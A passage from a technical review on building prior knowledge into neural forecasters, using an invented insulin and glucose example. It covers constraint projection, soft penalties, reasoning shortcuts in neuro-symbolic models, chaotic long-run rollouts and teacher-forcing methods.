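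(z₀ − 150)² + (z₁ − 156)² + (z₂ − 144)²  subject to z₀ ≥ z₁ ≥ z₂

The answer is 153, 153 and 144, which averages the two values in the wrong order.

When the true responses obey the rule, projection can't increase the total squared error, because the set of allowed answers is convex (it has no dents). If the true values are 150, 120 and 90, projection reduces the total squared error from 4,212 to 4,014. The forecasts now obey the rule, but the one for 2 units is still 54 mg/dL too high.

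The guarantee doesn't depend on how the network was trained, but it covers only the doses being compared, and the network must run once for each dose. Projection also can't add an insulin effect that the forecasts lack. For example, it changes forecasts of 140, 150 and 160 to 150, 150 and 150, but the dosing formula of Prendin and colleagues still recommends no insulin, as it would with the original forecasts.

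Von Rueden and colleagues also mention discarding forecasts that break a rule or marking them as suspicious. A pump then has no usable forecast and needs a safe fallback. But the marks show the people who maintain the network how many forecasts break the rule. If half of them do, the network has not learned what insulin does, and silent projection would hide that.

### Rules about a sequence

Every version of the insulin rule so far compares forecasts for one moment, but prior knowledge can also describe how a system moves from each state to the next.

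*Enforcing constraints for time series prediction in supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning* (Stinis, 2019) studies a network that learns a flow map, the function that takes a system's current state and returns its state a fixed time later. Applying the map repeatedly produces a rollout. Each step adds a small error, so the rollout soon reaches states that were not in the training data.

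Stinis therefore trained the network on noisy copies of each recorded state, with the clean next state as the target. A second term in the loss contained the known equations. With G for the network, z for a noisy state, x for the clean state one step later, Δt for the length of the step and f for the known rate of change, the loss for one variable is roughly

(G(z) − x)² + (G(z) − z − Δt·f(z) + Δt·a·z)²

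The first term trains the network to return to the recorded path. The known equations alone would conflict with this term, because they would not generally bring a disturbed state back in a single step. The last part, a·z, resolves the conflict by adding a correction, and training determines its strength, a. The penalty therefore enforces the known equations plus this learned correction.

Stinis tested the method on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system of three variables. The network trained on a path lasting 3 time units and then predicted 9 units from the same starting point. Training on noisy data alone gave fairly good forecasts, and adding the equation term improved them further. Training with the equations but without noise or a correction also gave better forecasts than training with no constraint. But the evidence is plots for one starting point, and Stinis notes that the runs without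 noise were chosen because they went well. The constraint is also soft, so the network can still violate the equations anywhere on a new path.

A fact about a long stretch of time is harder to write as a penalty, as Tsai, Fields and colleagues (2022) explain for an LSTM in *Path sampling of recurrent neural networks by incorporating known physics*. A penalty needs a formula that connects the violation to the network's raw output, so that training can work out which weights to change. Their LSTM outputs the probability of each possible next state, given the past. But the known fact may be how often a molecule changes shape, averaged over many long runs. Each predicted state becomes an input for the next prediction, so this average depends on long chains of probabilities, and there is usually no simple formula for it.

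Their method avoids the penalty. They train an ordinary LSTM, generate many series from it and calculate the quantity of interest, s, for each one. They then select a subset, choosing each series Γ with probability proportional to

e^(−Δλ·s(Γ))

The number Δλ is set so that the average of s in the subset equals the known value. Finally, a new LSTM is trained on the subset.

For example, suppose half of the weeks generated by a glucose model contain no lows and half contain two, but doctors know that the patient averages 0.5 lows per week. Keeping all the weeks without lows and a third of the others reduces the average from 1 low per week to 0.5, which corresponds to Δλ = 0.55.

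Tsai and colleagues tested the method on a small protein that coils to the left and to the right equally often. A short simulation happened to produce about half as much of one form as the other, and an LSTM trained on it reproduced the imbalance. They generated 200 series, selected 10 and trained a new LSTM on them, which restored the balance. Its output also came closer to a simulation ten times as long that was not used for training. In a simpler system with three states, they raised the average number of transitions per time step from 0.089 to close to a target of 0.13.

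The constraint applies only to averages, so in the glucose example a quarter of the selected weeks still contain two lows. The method also can't supply behaviour that the first LSTM never generates. The insulin rule doesn't fit the method because the rule compares two forecasts for the same history, so no single series can show whether the network satisfies it.

### When the knowledge is wrong or incomplete

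So far we have assumed that the rule is true. In Bielski and colleagues' turbine study, training with accurate rates of change reduced the forecast error by 30% to 40%, and a network trained on two recordings with these rates outperformed one trained on six without them. When the researchers allowed a 10% tolerance around each rate, the reduction was 15% to 20%. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the penalty weight using the same two recordings on which they tested the networks.

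They also entered the wrong rate on purpose. The penalty still helped when the rate was too high or too low by a factor of eight, but did harm when the error was larger. This tolerance is surprising, but the penalty also encoded the fact that power stays constant during steady running, which remained correct in every test. The result is therefore weak evidence that wrong knowledge is generally harmless.

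A wrong rule about insulin could do more damage. Suppose a programming error reverses the sign, so that the penalty applies to negative values of b, but the correct value, −30, also fits the data best. With a squared penalty and λ = 9, training gives b = −3. A hard constraint with the same error gives 0. More data of the same kind don't bring the soft version closer to −30, because the forecast error and the penalty are both averages and keep their relative weight.

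The original rule can also be false for the quantity a network forecasts. Too much insulin causes a low, and people treat lows by eating, so an extra unit now may be followed by higher glucose several hours later. The rule assumes that nothing else changes, but a forecast of what will actually happen includes the effect of eating, so enforcing the rule as a hard constraint would make the forecast worse.

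The training loss may not reveal a mistake in an equation, because a network can solve the wrong equation about as well as the right one. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, trained PINNs to calculate the flow of a fluid in a box with a sliding lid, and deliberately gave some the wrong viscosity. In one setting, errors of 5% to 100% in a viscosity-related coefficient changed the solution by 26% to 71%, but the training loss stayed between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct value. In some other problems, the loss rose by a factor of up to about four.

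They propose a way to find out which coefficient a finished network contains. If the residual has the form A − ν·B, where ν is the coefficient, the best estimate is

ν̂ = (A·B)/(B·B)

where each dot means multiplying the two quantities at every test point and adding up the results. The equation that Zhang and colleagues used for glucose has this form for the strength of insulin, S, with B equal to minus the insulin on board. In tests on another equation from fluid dynamics, the method flagged every network whose coefficient was off by 2% or more, and only 3 of 300 correct ones. In a further problem, where the wrong value had also entered the architecture, errors of up to 2% went undetected.

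This audit compares the network with the documented coefficient, so it can catch a typing error or a mix-up of units, but not a documented value that is wrong for the patient. If the file and the network both have S = 30 and the patient's true value is 20, the network still passes the audit.

Often the knowledge is true but only qualitative. The sign rule, for example, allows b = 0, so a cautious designer might also require b to lie between −60 and −10. If an unconstrained fit to incomplete records would give +10, the best allowed fit is −10, at the edge of the range. The estimated insulin effect then comes entirely from the designer's choice of range. For the invented patient, whose true value is −30, a controller set to lower glucose by 90 mg/dL would give 9 units instead of 3, even though the forecaster satisfies every constraint.

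## Why can a network obey a rule without sharing its meaning?

The insulin rule relates two quantities that devices record, a dose and a glucose level, but many other rules contain terms that no sensor measures. For example, an engineer may want to replace a part once thermal stress is high, and a doctor may want a pump to hold back correction doses during a meal. A network can learn to infer from the raw readings when "thermal stress" or "meal" applies, but it may then follow the rule perfectly while its "meal" label corresponds to something else.

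### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares a purely symbolic program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, not to the things they refer to. Such a program combines symbols by their shape alone, and any meaning they have comes from the people who read them. Replacing "pedestrian" with "X17" throughout would therefore change none of the program's decisions.

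Harnad proposed solving the problem by combining a neural network with a symbolic system. The network would learn to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input, with feedback that gave it the correct names. The symbolic system could then define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and the new symbol would inherit its connection to the world from the two old ones. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad raised the problem only for symbolic AI.

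Today's neuro-symbolic predictors have roughly this structure. A network called the concept extractor turns raw input into concepts, and fixed rules turn those concepts into an output. But these systems usually lack the feedback about names. Labelling every concept is expensive, so designers train the whole system on correct final outputs alone. The symbols then depend on the world, but not necessarily on the things they are named after. Symbols that inherit their meaning from other symbols, as Harnad describes, also inherit their mistakes. If a network's "overheating" actually responds to vibration, then "thermal stress", defined as accumulated overheating, is wrong too.

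### Red lights and pedestrians

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. In a simple version, the car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training data contain pictures and the correct action, but nothing that marks the lights or the people. Suppose one network learns the intended concepts, another swaps them, and another reports "red light" for both and never reports "pedestrian":

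| Actual scene | Action, all three networks | Horn, intended concepts | Horn, swapped | Horn, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | No | No | No |
| Red light only | Stop | No | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Stop | Yes | Yes | No |

All three networks follow the stopping rule in every possible scene, so testing that rule cannot distinguish them. They differ only when somebody reuses the concepts in a new rule, such as "sound the horn for a pedestrian". The swapped network then sounds the horn at red lights, and the merged one never sounds it.

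Training can't distinguish the networks either. In a common design, the probability of stopping for a picture x is

P(stop | x) = P(red only | x) + P(pedestrian only | x) + P(both | x)

For a picture of a pedestrian, one network might give these three terms the values 0.05, 0.90 and 0.03, and another might give them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.03. Both sets add up to 0.98, so the networks have the same training loss, which depends only on the sum. Similarly, the earlier glucose data determined the sum of two weights but not the individual weights.

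### How many wrong meanings fit?

Write g for the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) for the combination that the network reports, and β(c) for the output that the rules derive from a combination c. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some g

The number of possible shortcuts is the number of maps α that satisfy the first condition, minus one for the correct map. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a review of the subject, note that an output which follows from M different combinations multiplies the number of maps by M^M when the data are complete. "Stop" follows from three combinations and "go" from one, which gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 maps. Changing the rules, the data or the network changes the count:

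| Rules and network | Scenes in the training data | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | All four kinds | 27 | 26 |
| Stopping rule | None with both a light and a pedestrian | 36 | 35 |
| Stopping rule | None with pedestrians | 48 | 47 |
| Stopping rule and horn rule | All four kinds | 4 | 3 |
| Stopping rule, each concept computed only from its own object | All four kinds | 1 | 0 |

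With both rules, the network must recognise pedestrians correctly but can still be wrong about whether there is also a red light. More data can't reduce the count below 26 for the stopping rule alone.

In other tasks, a few extra examples are enough to rule out wrong readings. The review describes a network that is given two handwritten digits and trained only on their sum. If the training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

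Nobody can do this counting by hand for a large set of rules. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove that deciding whether a rule set allows any shortcut is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class coNP. Counting the shortcuts is harder still. They also give a repair procedure that adds constraints until only the intended map remains, and they test their approach on eight benchmark domains. But any added constraint must be true. The review observes that nobody can change the rule of addition to make digits easier to tell apart.

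The count measures how many solutions are possible and doesn't predict which one training will find. Some shortcuts are also the same mistake. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) suggests treating two shortcuts as one failure if a symmetry of the rules turns one into the other. For example, merging both concepts into "red light" is the same failure as merging both into "pedestrian", because the stopping rule treats the two concepts alike.

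A network can satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains. For example, a network that never reports a meal never breaks the rule that a meal raises glucose. This is most likely when the rules provide most of the supervision and there are few labels.

### Rule accuracy beside concept accuracy

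In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether trained networks take these shortcuts. They compared three methods: DeepProbLog, which builds the rules into the output step; the semantic loss, which adds a penalty for breaking them; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For each of two small tasks, they trained on every combination of concepts and collected 30 nearly perfect networks per method. All 90 networks trained to say whether the number of ones among three binary digits was odd had learned a shortcut. Among those trained to add two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% had learned one, depending on the method. No network learned a shortcut when it was made to process each digit separately.

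Separate processing was not enough when the data were incomplete. In another addition task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The table gives F1 scores for this task and two others. An F1 score combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 100. The digit results are for the semantic loss, and the driving results are for DeepProbLog.

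| Task | Training | F1 on outputs | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, 16 pairs | Outputs only | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Sums, 16 pairs | With reconstruction of the image | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Sums, 16 pairs | With some concept labels | 99.3 | 21.5 |
| Sums, 16 pairs | With both | 99.3 | 61.5 |
| A few selected pairs | Sum only | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| A few selected pairs | Product only | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| A few selected pairs | Sum and product together | 100.0 | 99.8 |
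| Real driving scenes | Outputs only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Real driving scenes | With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

A concept score of 0.2 is much worse than guessing, which would get about one digit in ten right. These networks had learned a consistent but wrong code for the digits. The researchers chose the 16 pairs to make this possible, so the result shows how bad a shortcut can be but doesn't establish how bad shortcuts usually are.

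The driving scenes, from a dataset called BDD-OIA, are a more realistic test, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The gap between action and concept scores overstates the effect of shortcuts here, because even networks trained with concept labels scored only about 60 on concepts. It is fairer to compare the concept score without those labels, 39.4, with the score with them, 60.5. Some of that difference may also be ordinary error, since a network that scores 71.4 on actions is far from perfect. But Marconato and colleagues found that, for certain actions, the network reported the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene, which is what a shortcut would produce.

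### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it reduced the action score on the driving scenes by about three points. It can also require many labels, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations, though many never occur. In their review, Marconato and colleagues describe a cheaper version that compares each input with a few labelled examples of every concept. This works if inputs that share a concept end up close together inside the network. Having a large pretrained model write the labels also saves money, but such models make mistakes even on basic concepts.

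Training on several tasks that share concepts produced the best result in the table, but someone has to find suitable tasks and label their outputs. It's also easy to overestimate what a second task rules out. In the review's example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, learning products as well as sums still allows an incorrect reading, contrary to the review's claim. Reading every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 changes neither the sum, 9, nor the product, 20. Adding a pair of fives to the example would rule this out.

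Reconstruction requires no labels. A second network, the decoder, has to redraw the input from the concepts, so the first network can't use one concept for two things that look different. The first network can still swap two concepts, because the decoder can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever it receives "red light". Reconstruction also needs extra computation, and redrawing a street is much harder than redrawing a digit.

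Swapped concepts are easier to repair afterwards than merged ones. A few labelled examples can show that the two names need exchanging, but renaming cannot separate concepts that the network has merged.

Another approach is to assume that shortcuts will remain and try to make the network uncertain about the concepts they affect. Treating each concept's uncertainty as independent doesn't work. If a network gives "red light" and "pedestrian" independent 50% probabilities, it gives "neither" a 25% probability and will sometimes fail to predict "stop". A method called BEARS instead trains several networks, usually five to ten, and rewards differences in their concept predictions. One may predict only a red light and another only a pedestrian. Their average leaves it uncertain which is present, but every network still predicts "stop". NeSyDM gets a similar effect from one larger generative model,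 which can represent that at least one of the two concepts must be present. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds outside knowledge about how concepts are related, as a preference that training can override.

People can use uncertainty to decide which concepts to distrust and which to label first, though it doesn't correct any of them. This helps because ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors tend to assign high confidence to their wrong concepts. The review lists four remedies that researchers have tried on the driving scenes, including concept labels, and none removed every shortcut.

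### When does a meal begin?

The driving example applies almost unchanged to glucose. Suppose an alarm should sound if and only if the pump's tube is blocked or the person has eaten without taking insulin. Both make glucose rise, and the training data record only the rises. The same 26 shortcuts are possible. A network that swaps the two causes sounds every alarm correctly, but a pump that uses the network's concepts would respond to a blocked tube by trying to deliver more insulin through it.

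Some concepts avoid the problem because they are defined by a measured quantity. Detecting "glucose below 70 mg/dL" takes only a correct sensor, not a learned detector. "Meal" has no such definition. A meal could begin at the first bite, the log entry or the rise in glucose, and these can be several five-minute steps apart. The onset of stress in a machine part is just as vague, because damage accumulates gradually. People who label the data have to choose a boundary, and they may choose different ones.

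Without labels for individual steps, almost nothing constrains the timing. If the training data show only that an hour contained exactly one meal onset, that onset could be in any of twelve steps, and the formula above gives 12¹², or about 9 trillion, maps. Most are absurd, but some are easy to learn, such as always marking the middle of the hour. A network might also mark boluses as meals, since the two usually occur together, and would then report a meal whenever someone took a correction dose.

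*Time to Reason* (2026) studies this kind of learning with sequences of images. The network must identify what each image shows, but training reveals only whether the whole sequence complies with a rule, such as "do not package until inspection has been completed". This rule doesn't mention storage or transport, so if the images include both, the network can swap their labels or treat them as one category without affecting any answer. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) calls such shortcuts unremovable, because they would remain even if the training data contained every possible observation.

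The remedies also look weaker for signals than for images. A designer can crop a picture around a pedestrian and process that part separately, but a meal and a blocked tube both affect the same glucose reading. Labels are also scarce and often wrong. One OhioT1DM participant left most meals out of the log, and training on such a log would teach a network to classify most meals as non-meals. Similarly, annotators in the driving study had often marked the concepts needed for "turn left" as absent, and concept labels did not help with that action. It is unknown how often glucose-forecasting networks take such shortcuts, because the experiments above all used images or simple binary inputs.

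### Does the meaning matter if the output is right?

Harnad limited his claim in a footnote, where he wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that if symbols alone produce all the performance someone wants from a machine, there is no reason to demand more. The 2025 review similarly concludes that shortcuts do no harm where people need only accurate outputs that comply with the rules. This seems right for a glucose alarm that does nothing except sound, because its user can compare each alarm with what glucose does next, and it makes no difference what the network labels as a meal.

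The argument fails when anything else uses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance with a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the rule also lets it drive at them. A more ordinary case of reuse is learning a second task. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), which introduced the term "reasoning shortcut", DeepProbLog learned good concepts on one task and lost them while learning the next, although its outputs remained accurate on both.

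A network's explanation can also be wrong when its behavior is right. For example, a car might correctly stop for a pedestrian but report that it stopped for a red light when there was none. An engineer who trusts that explanation will look for the fault in the wrong place.

The most serious failure concerns safety proofs. An engineer might prove that a pump never gives a correction dose while its network reports a meal. If the network never reports a meal, the proof can still be valid, but it does not restrict what the pump does while someone is eating.

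## Why does a network that predicts the next step well go wrong over long runs?

Forecasting days or weeks ahead is hard even for a network whose concepts all represent what they are supposed to. In a rollout, an error too small to notice in one step feeds into every later prediction and can grow until the forecast is useless.

Suppose an illness has raised a patient's background glucose by 20 mg/dL. As the patient recovers, the excess shrinks by 0.1% every five minutes, so each step leaves 0.999 times the previous excess. A network has learned almost the right rule, but it multiplies the excess by 1.001 at each step, so its predicted excess grows by 0.1%.

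| Time | Steps | True excess (mg/dL) | Predicted excess (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 19.98 | 20.02 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| 1 day | 288 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| 1 week | 2,016 | 2.7 | 150 |
| 2 weeks | 4,032 | 0.35 | 1,125 |

The error in the first step is 0.04 mg/dL, or 0.2% of the excess. After a week, the true excess has shrunk to 13% of its starting value, while the predicted excess has grown to 7.5 times its starting value.

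A network that multiplies by 0.997 makes an equally large error in the first step, in the other direction. But after a week it predicts an excess of 0.05 mg/dL, only 2.6 mg/dL too low. The one-step errors of the two networks are the same size, so they can't show which network will fail. Here, that depends on whether the multiplier is above or below 1.

### Attractors and Lyapunov exponents

An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from every starting point in a surrounding region (its basin) and then never leaves. It can be a single resting state, a repeating cycle, or a chaotic set, in which the system stays within bounds but never exactly repeats itself. In the example, the true system has an attractor at an excess of zero, but the network has none because any nonzero excess grows without limit.

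The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which a small gap between two neighbouring paths grows:

gap(t) ≈ gap(0) · e^(λt)

The exponent is about −0.001 per step for the true system above and +0.001 for the network. A positive exponent in a system that stays within bounds is the standard sign of chaos.

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially, so even a perfect model's forecast soon diverges from the true path. With a Lyapunov exponent λ of 0.9 per time unit, close to that of the Lorenz equations, an error of 0.001 reaches size 1 after ln(1,000)/0.9, or about 7.7 time units. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only 2.6 units. Noise shortens the usable forecast further. In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling*, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) ran the Lorenz equations three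 times from the same start and, with 10% noise, considered prediction hopeless beyond 1/λ, or about 1.1 time units.

Nobody can therefore require a model of a chaotic system to follow the exact path for long. It can still be required to have the right long-term statistics, such as how often the system visits each part of its range. One measure of this divides the possible states into boxes and calculates

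D = Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ/qₖ)

where pₖ is the share of time the real system spends in box k and qₖ is the model's share. A perfect match gives 0. A second measure, the Hellinger distance, compares how strongly each frequency appears in the two series, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

The usual squared error can favour the wrong model over long runs. Suppose a patient's glucose averages 150 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 50. Far enough ahead, a network that always outputs 150 has an RMSE of 50. A network that generates perfectly realistic days, but not the particular days that follow, has an RMSE of about 71, because its own variation adds to the patient's. The constant prediction has the lower error, but it never drops below 70, so it can't be used to estimate how often the patient will have lows. The same problem would arise even if glucose weren't chaotic, because no network can predict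 what someone will eat a week ahead.

### Gradients that must explode

The usual training loss covers only short windows. The glucose benchmark scores its LSTM at most an hour ahead, when the two paths in the first table differ by about 0.5 mg/dL. This difference is far smaller than the LSTM's usual error, so training hardly penalises the wrong multiplier.

Training on week-long rollouts would reveal the mistake in this example. For chaotic systems, longer rollouts create a new problem, as Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*. To find out how a weight affected the error at time t, training has to work out how the hidden state at t depends on each earlier state, at time r:

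∂zₜ/∂zᵣ = Jₜ · Jₜ₋₁ · … · Jᵣ₊₁

Each J is a matrix of slopes that shows how strongly one state responds to small changes in the state before it. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run growth rate of the same product:

λ = lim (1/T) · ln ‖J_T · … · J₂‖ as T grows

With an exponent of 0.9, the product grows to about 8,100 after ten time units and 66 million after twenty. A network that reproduces a chaotic system must also have a positive exponent, so its gradients explode. Mikhaeil and colleagues proved this for several architectures, including standard recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. When a network settles into a stable resting state or cycle, its gradients stay bounded.

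Designers can restrict a network's weights to keep the gradients under control, but restrictions that guarantee this also prevent the network from being chaotic. Gradient clipping, another common fix, limits the size of each update. In Mikhaeil and colleagues' tests, networks trained with clipping, even LSTMs, reproduced the attractors much worse than networks trained with their own method. One likely reason is that clipping shrinks the whole gradient, so exploded contributions from the distant past still outweigh the rest.

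### Pulling the network back on track

Teacher forcing replaces the network's state with one inferred from the data during training. If this happens at every step, the network never has to continue from its own errors, as it must in a rollout. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore used sparse teacher forcing:

1. Infer a hidden state from the current measurement by inverting the output layer.
2. Let the network run freely for τ steps, comparing each prediction with the data.
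3. Replace its state with a newly inferred one, and repeat.

Each replacement puts the path back on track and breaks the product of slopes, so no chain of gradients continues past it. If τ is too short, the network doesn't learn slow behaviour. If it is too long, the gradients explode. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend

τ = ln 2/λ

which is the time an error takes to double. An LSTM trained on the Lorenz equations reproduced the attractor well with τ = 30 steps, but not with 5 or 200. For a temperature record from the German city of Jena, the formula gives about 41 steps, which agreed well with the best intervals in their tests. Resetting the state to zero instead of the inferred value ruined the results, so breaking up the gradients isn't enough.

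Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, apply a weaker correction at every step. They mix the network's state z with the inferred state z̄:

z̃ₜ = (1 − α)·zₜ + α·z̄ₜ

This multiplies every J in the product by 1 − α. If no step stretches a gap by more than a factor s, choosing α = 1 − 1/s keeps the product from exploding. For example, if s is 1.25, α is 0.2, and each step now stretches a gap by at most 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In practice this worst-case value was too cautious, so Hess and colleagues either searched for the best α or estimated it from the stretching along the recorded data.

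They tested the method on a minute of one person's electrical brain activity (EEG), using a recurrent network built from linear pieces. The table compares the method with other approaches.

| Network and training | Long-run mismatch D | Frequency distance | Squared error 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear, generalised forcing | 2.1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Piecewise-linear, sparse forcing | 14 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
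| Neural ODE (learns a differential equation) | 20 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| LSTM, ordinary training on short windows | 30 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

Sparse forcing had less than half the short-term error of generalised forcing, but almost seven times the long-run mismatch. The comparison slightly favours generalised forcing, because Hess and colleagues searched for its best α but set sparse forcing's τ by formula. With an automatically chosen α, generalised forcing's mismatch was still only 2.4. On a heart recording, generalised forcing was better on all three measures. It didn't bring similar gains to another piecewise-linear design, so its benefit depends on the network as well as the training.

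*Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes both methods as interventions that change the network's dynamics during training. The trained network has to run without them, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee a good rollout.

### Putting long-run statistics into the loss

A designer can also penalise wrong statistics directly. Durstewitz and colleagues review several such methods, including one by Platt and colleagues (2023), whose loss has the form

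L = ε₁·‖C_data − C_model‖² + ε₂·(weighted forecast error)

C holds long-run quantities such as the largest Lyapunov exponent, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the balance between the two terms. The weights on the forecast error fall with time because the paths will separate anyway. Platt and colleagues minimised this loss with search methods that don't need gradients. Adding a single Lyapunov exponent to the loss significantly improved the long-term forecasts of reservoir computers, recurrent networks whose training changes only the output layer.

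Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead compare the distributions of chosen statistics in real and generated series. Park and colleagues (2024) match the slopes J directly. This works in simulations but is rarely possible with real data, because nobody knows the true slopes.

For glucose, C could include the share of readings below 70 mg/dL, but the designer would need a second statistic for how long each low lasts. The penalty is also a soft constraint, so it has the same weaknesses as other soft constraints.

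### Forecasters compared with reconstructions

Durstewitz and colleagues argue that the field should aim to reconstruct the system behind a series, as these training methods do, instead of only predicting its next values. They compared both kinds of model on eight real series and measured long-run behaviour over rollouts of 10,000 steps.

The table covers foundation models used without further training. DynaMix is the only one trained for reconstruction. The competitor in each column is whichever of Chronos, Chronos-2, TiRex and Panda did best on that measure. The short-term error is scaled by the error of a simple forecast. Lower is better on every measure.

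| Series | Long-run D, DynaMix | Long-run D, best competitor | Short-term error, DynaMix | Short-term error, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 0.60 | 1.58 | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| Road traffic | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Cloud computing requests | 0.67 | 2.10 | 2.62 | 1.44 |
| Soil temperature | 0.06 | 1.15 | 1.89 | 1.59 |
| Air pressure | 0.18 | 3.23 | 4.21 | 4.72 |
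| Brain scan (fMRI) | 0.23 | 5.29 | 2.03 | 2.53 |
| EEG | 0.18 | 6.79 | 3.00 | 2.38 |
| Airline passengers | 0.78 | 6.55 | 2.83 | 1.43 |

DynaMix matched the long-run statistics best on seven of the eight series, using about 10,000 parameters, while its competitors have tens or hundreds of millions. Durstewitz and colleagues say it often outperforms them on short-term forecasts too. It did so in 14 of the 32 individual comparisons, but it had the lowest short-term error on only two series.

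Among models trained separately on each series, those built for reconstruction had the lowest long-run mismatch on six series. AutoARIMA, a classical statistical method, had the lowest on cloud requests and airline passengers. Passenger numbers tend to grow over the years, so they may have no attractor to reconstruct. AutoARIMA also had the lowest short-term error on four series, but on one of them, air pressure, its long-run mismatch of 13.26 was the worst of all six models.

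When long forecasts failed, many ordinary forecasting models settled on a flat line, which squared error rewards, or diverged to extreme values. Chronos tended to repeat a stretch of its input.

These results need independent confirmation, because DynaMix and two of the separately trained reconstruction models come from Durstewitz's laboratory. The measure D also depends on the size of the boxes. The two weather series come from a single German city, so they are weak evidence about learned models of the whole atmosphere.

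Durstewitz and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real systems are noisy, only partly observed and driven by outside events. They reply that past readings can stand in for unmeasured variables. According to a theorem they cite, a series of single measurements is generally enough to recover an attractor if the model receives more than 2d past values at once, where d is the attractor's dimension. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so five values are enough. But the theorem applies to systems that run without outside input, so it doesn't cover events such as a patient's next meal, which past glucose readings can't reveal.

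The objection also matters less for some uses than for others. A simulator for trying out a new pump setting over two weeks needs good long-run statistics, but an alarm that predicts an hour ahead doesn't.

### Can transformers do it?

Durstewitz and colleagues say they know of no transformer that can reconstruct a dynamical system by their measures. They attribute this to the architecture, which they think lacks a natural representation of time.

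The results suggest that training matters more than architecture. TiRex, a recurrent network trained for forecasting, had a long-run mismatch that ranged from 3.00 to 9.20. Panda, a transformer, was trained entirely on simulated dynamical systems, but for short-term prediction, and it did no better. Mamba is another architecture from outside this field, and training a Mamba-based model with generalised teacher forcing reduced its mismatch on EEG data from 11.45 to 4.86.

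Other work is more favourable to transformers. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained a very small transformer on one simulated system and tested it on another. From its predictions, they estimated the probability of moving from each short pattern of values to the next. These probabilities implied a long-run distribution close to the true system's, and the match improved when the transformer saw a longer history.

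This result conflicts with the idea that transformers can't capture dynamics at all. But Bao and colleagues calculated the probabilities from real histories of the new system, so the result doesn't show that the transformer stays on the attractor when it runs on its own output. Good single-step predictions aren't enough to show that, because the network with a multiplier of 1.001 also makes them.

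Alcalde, Widhalm and Yılmaz (2026), in *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics*, claim that their one-layer transformer accurately captures long-term dynamics in chaotic systems. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, report that transformers can reconstruct unseen systems from incomplete observations, though filling gaps in a record may be easier than making a long forecast. The evidence supports the claim that today's forecasting transformers, trained on short-term error, behave poorly over long runs, but it does not establish that the architecture itself is the limit.

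### Stability by construction

Some designers build models that cannot produce runaway forecasts. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (Manek and Kolter, 2020) does this with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at one resting state and positive everywhere else. If V always falls as the system moves, the system must approach that resting state.

An ordinary network proposes a rate of change, f̂(x). The design then removes whatever part of it would stop V from falling at a rate of at least α:

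f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·f̂(x) + α·V)/‖∇V‖²

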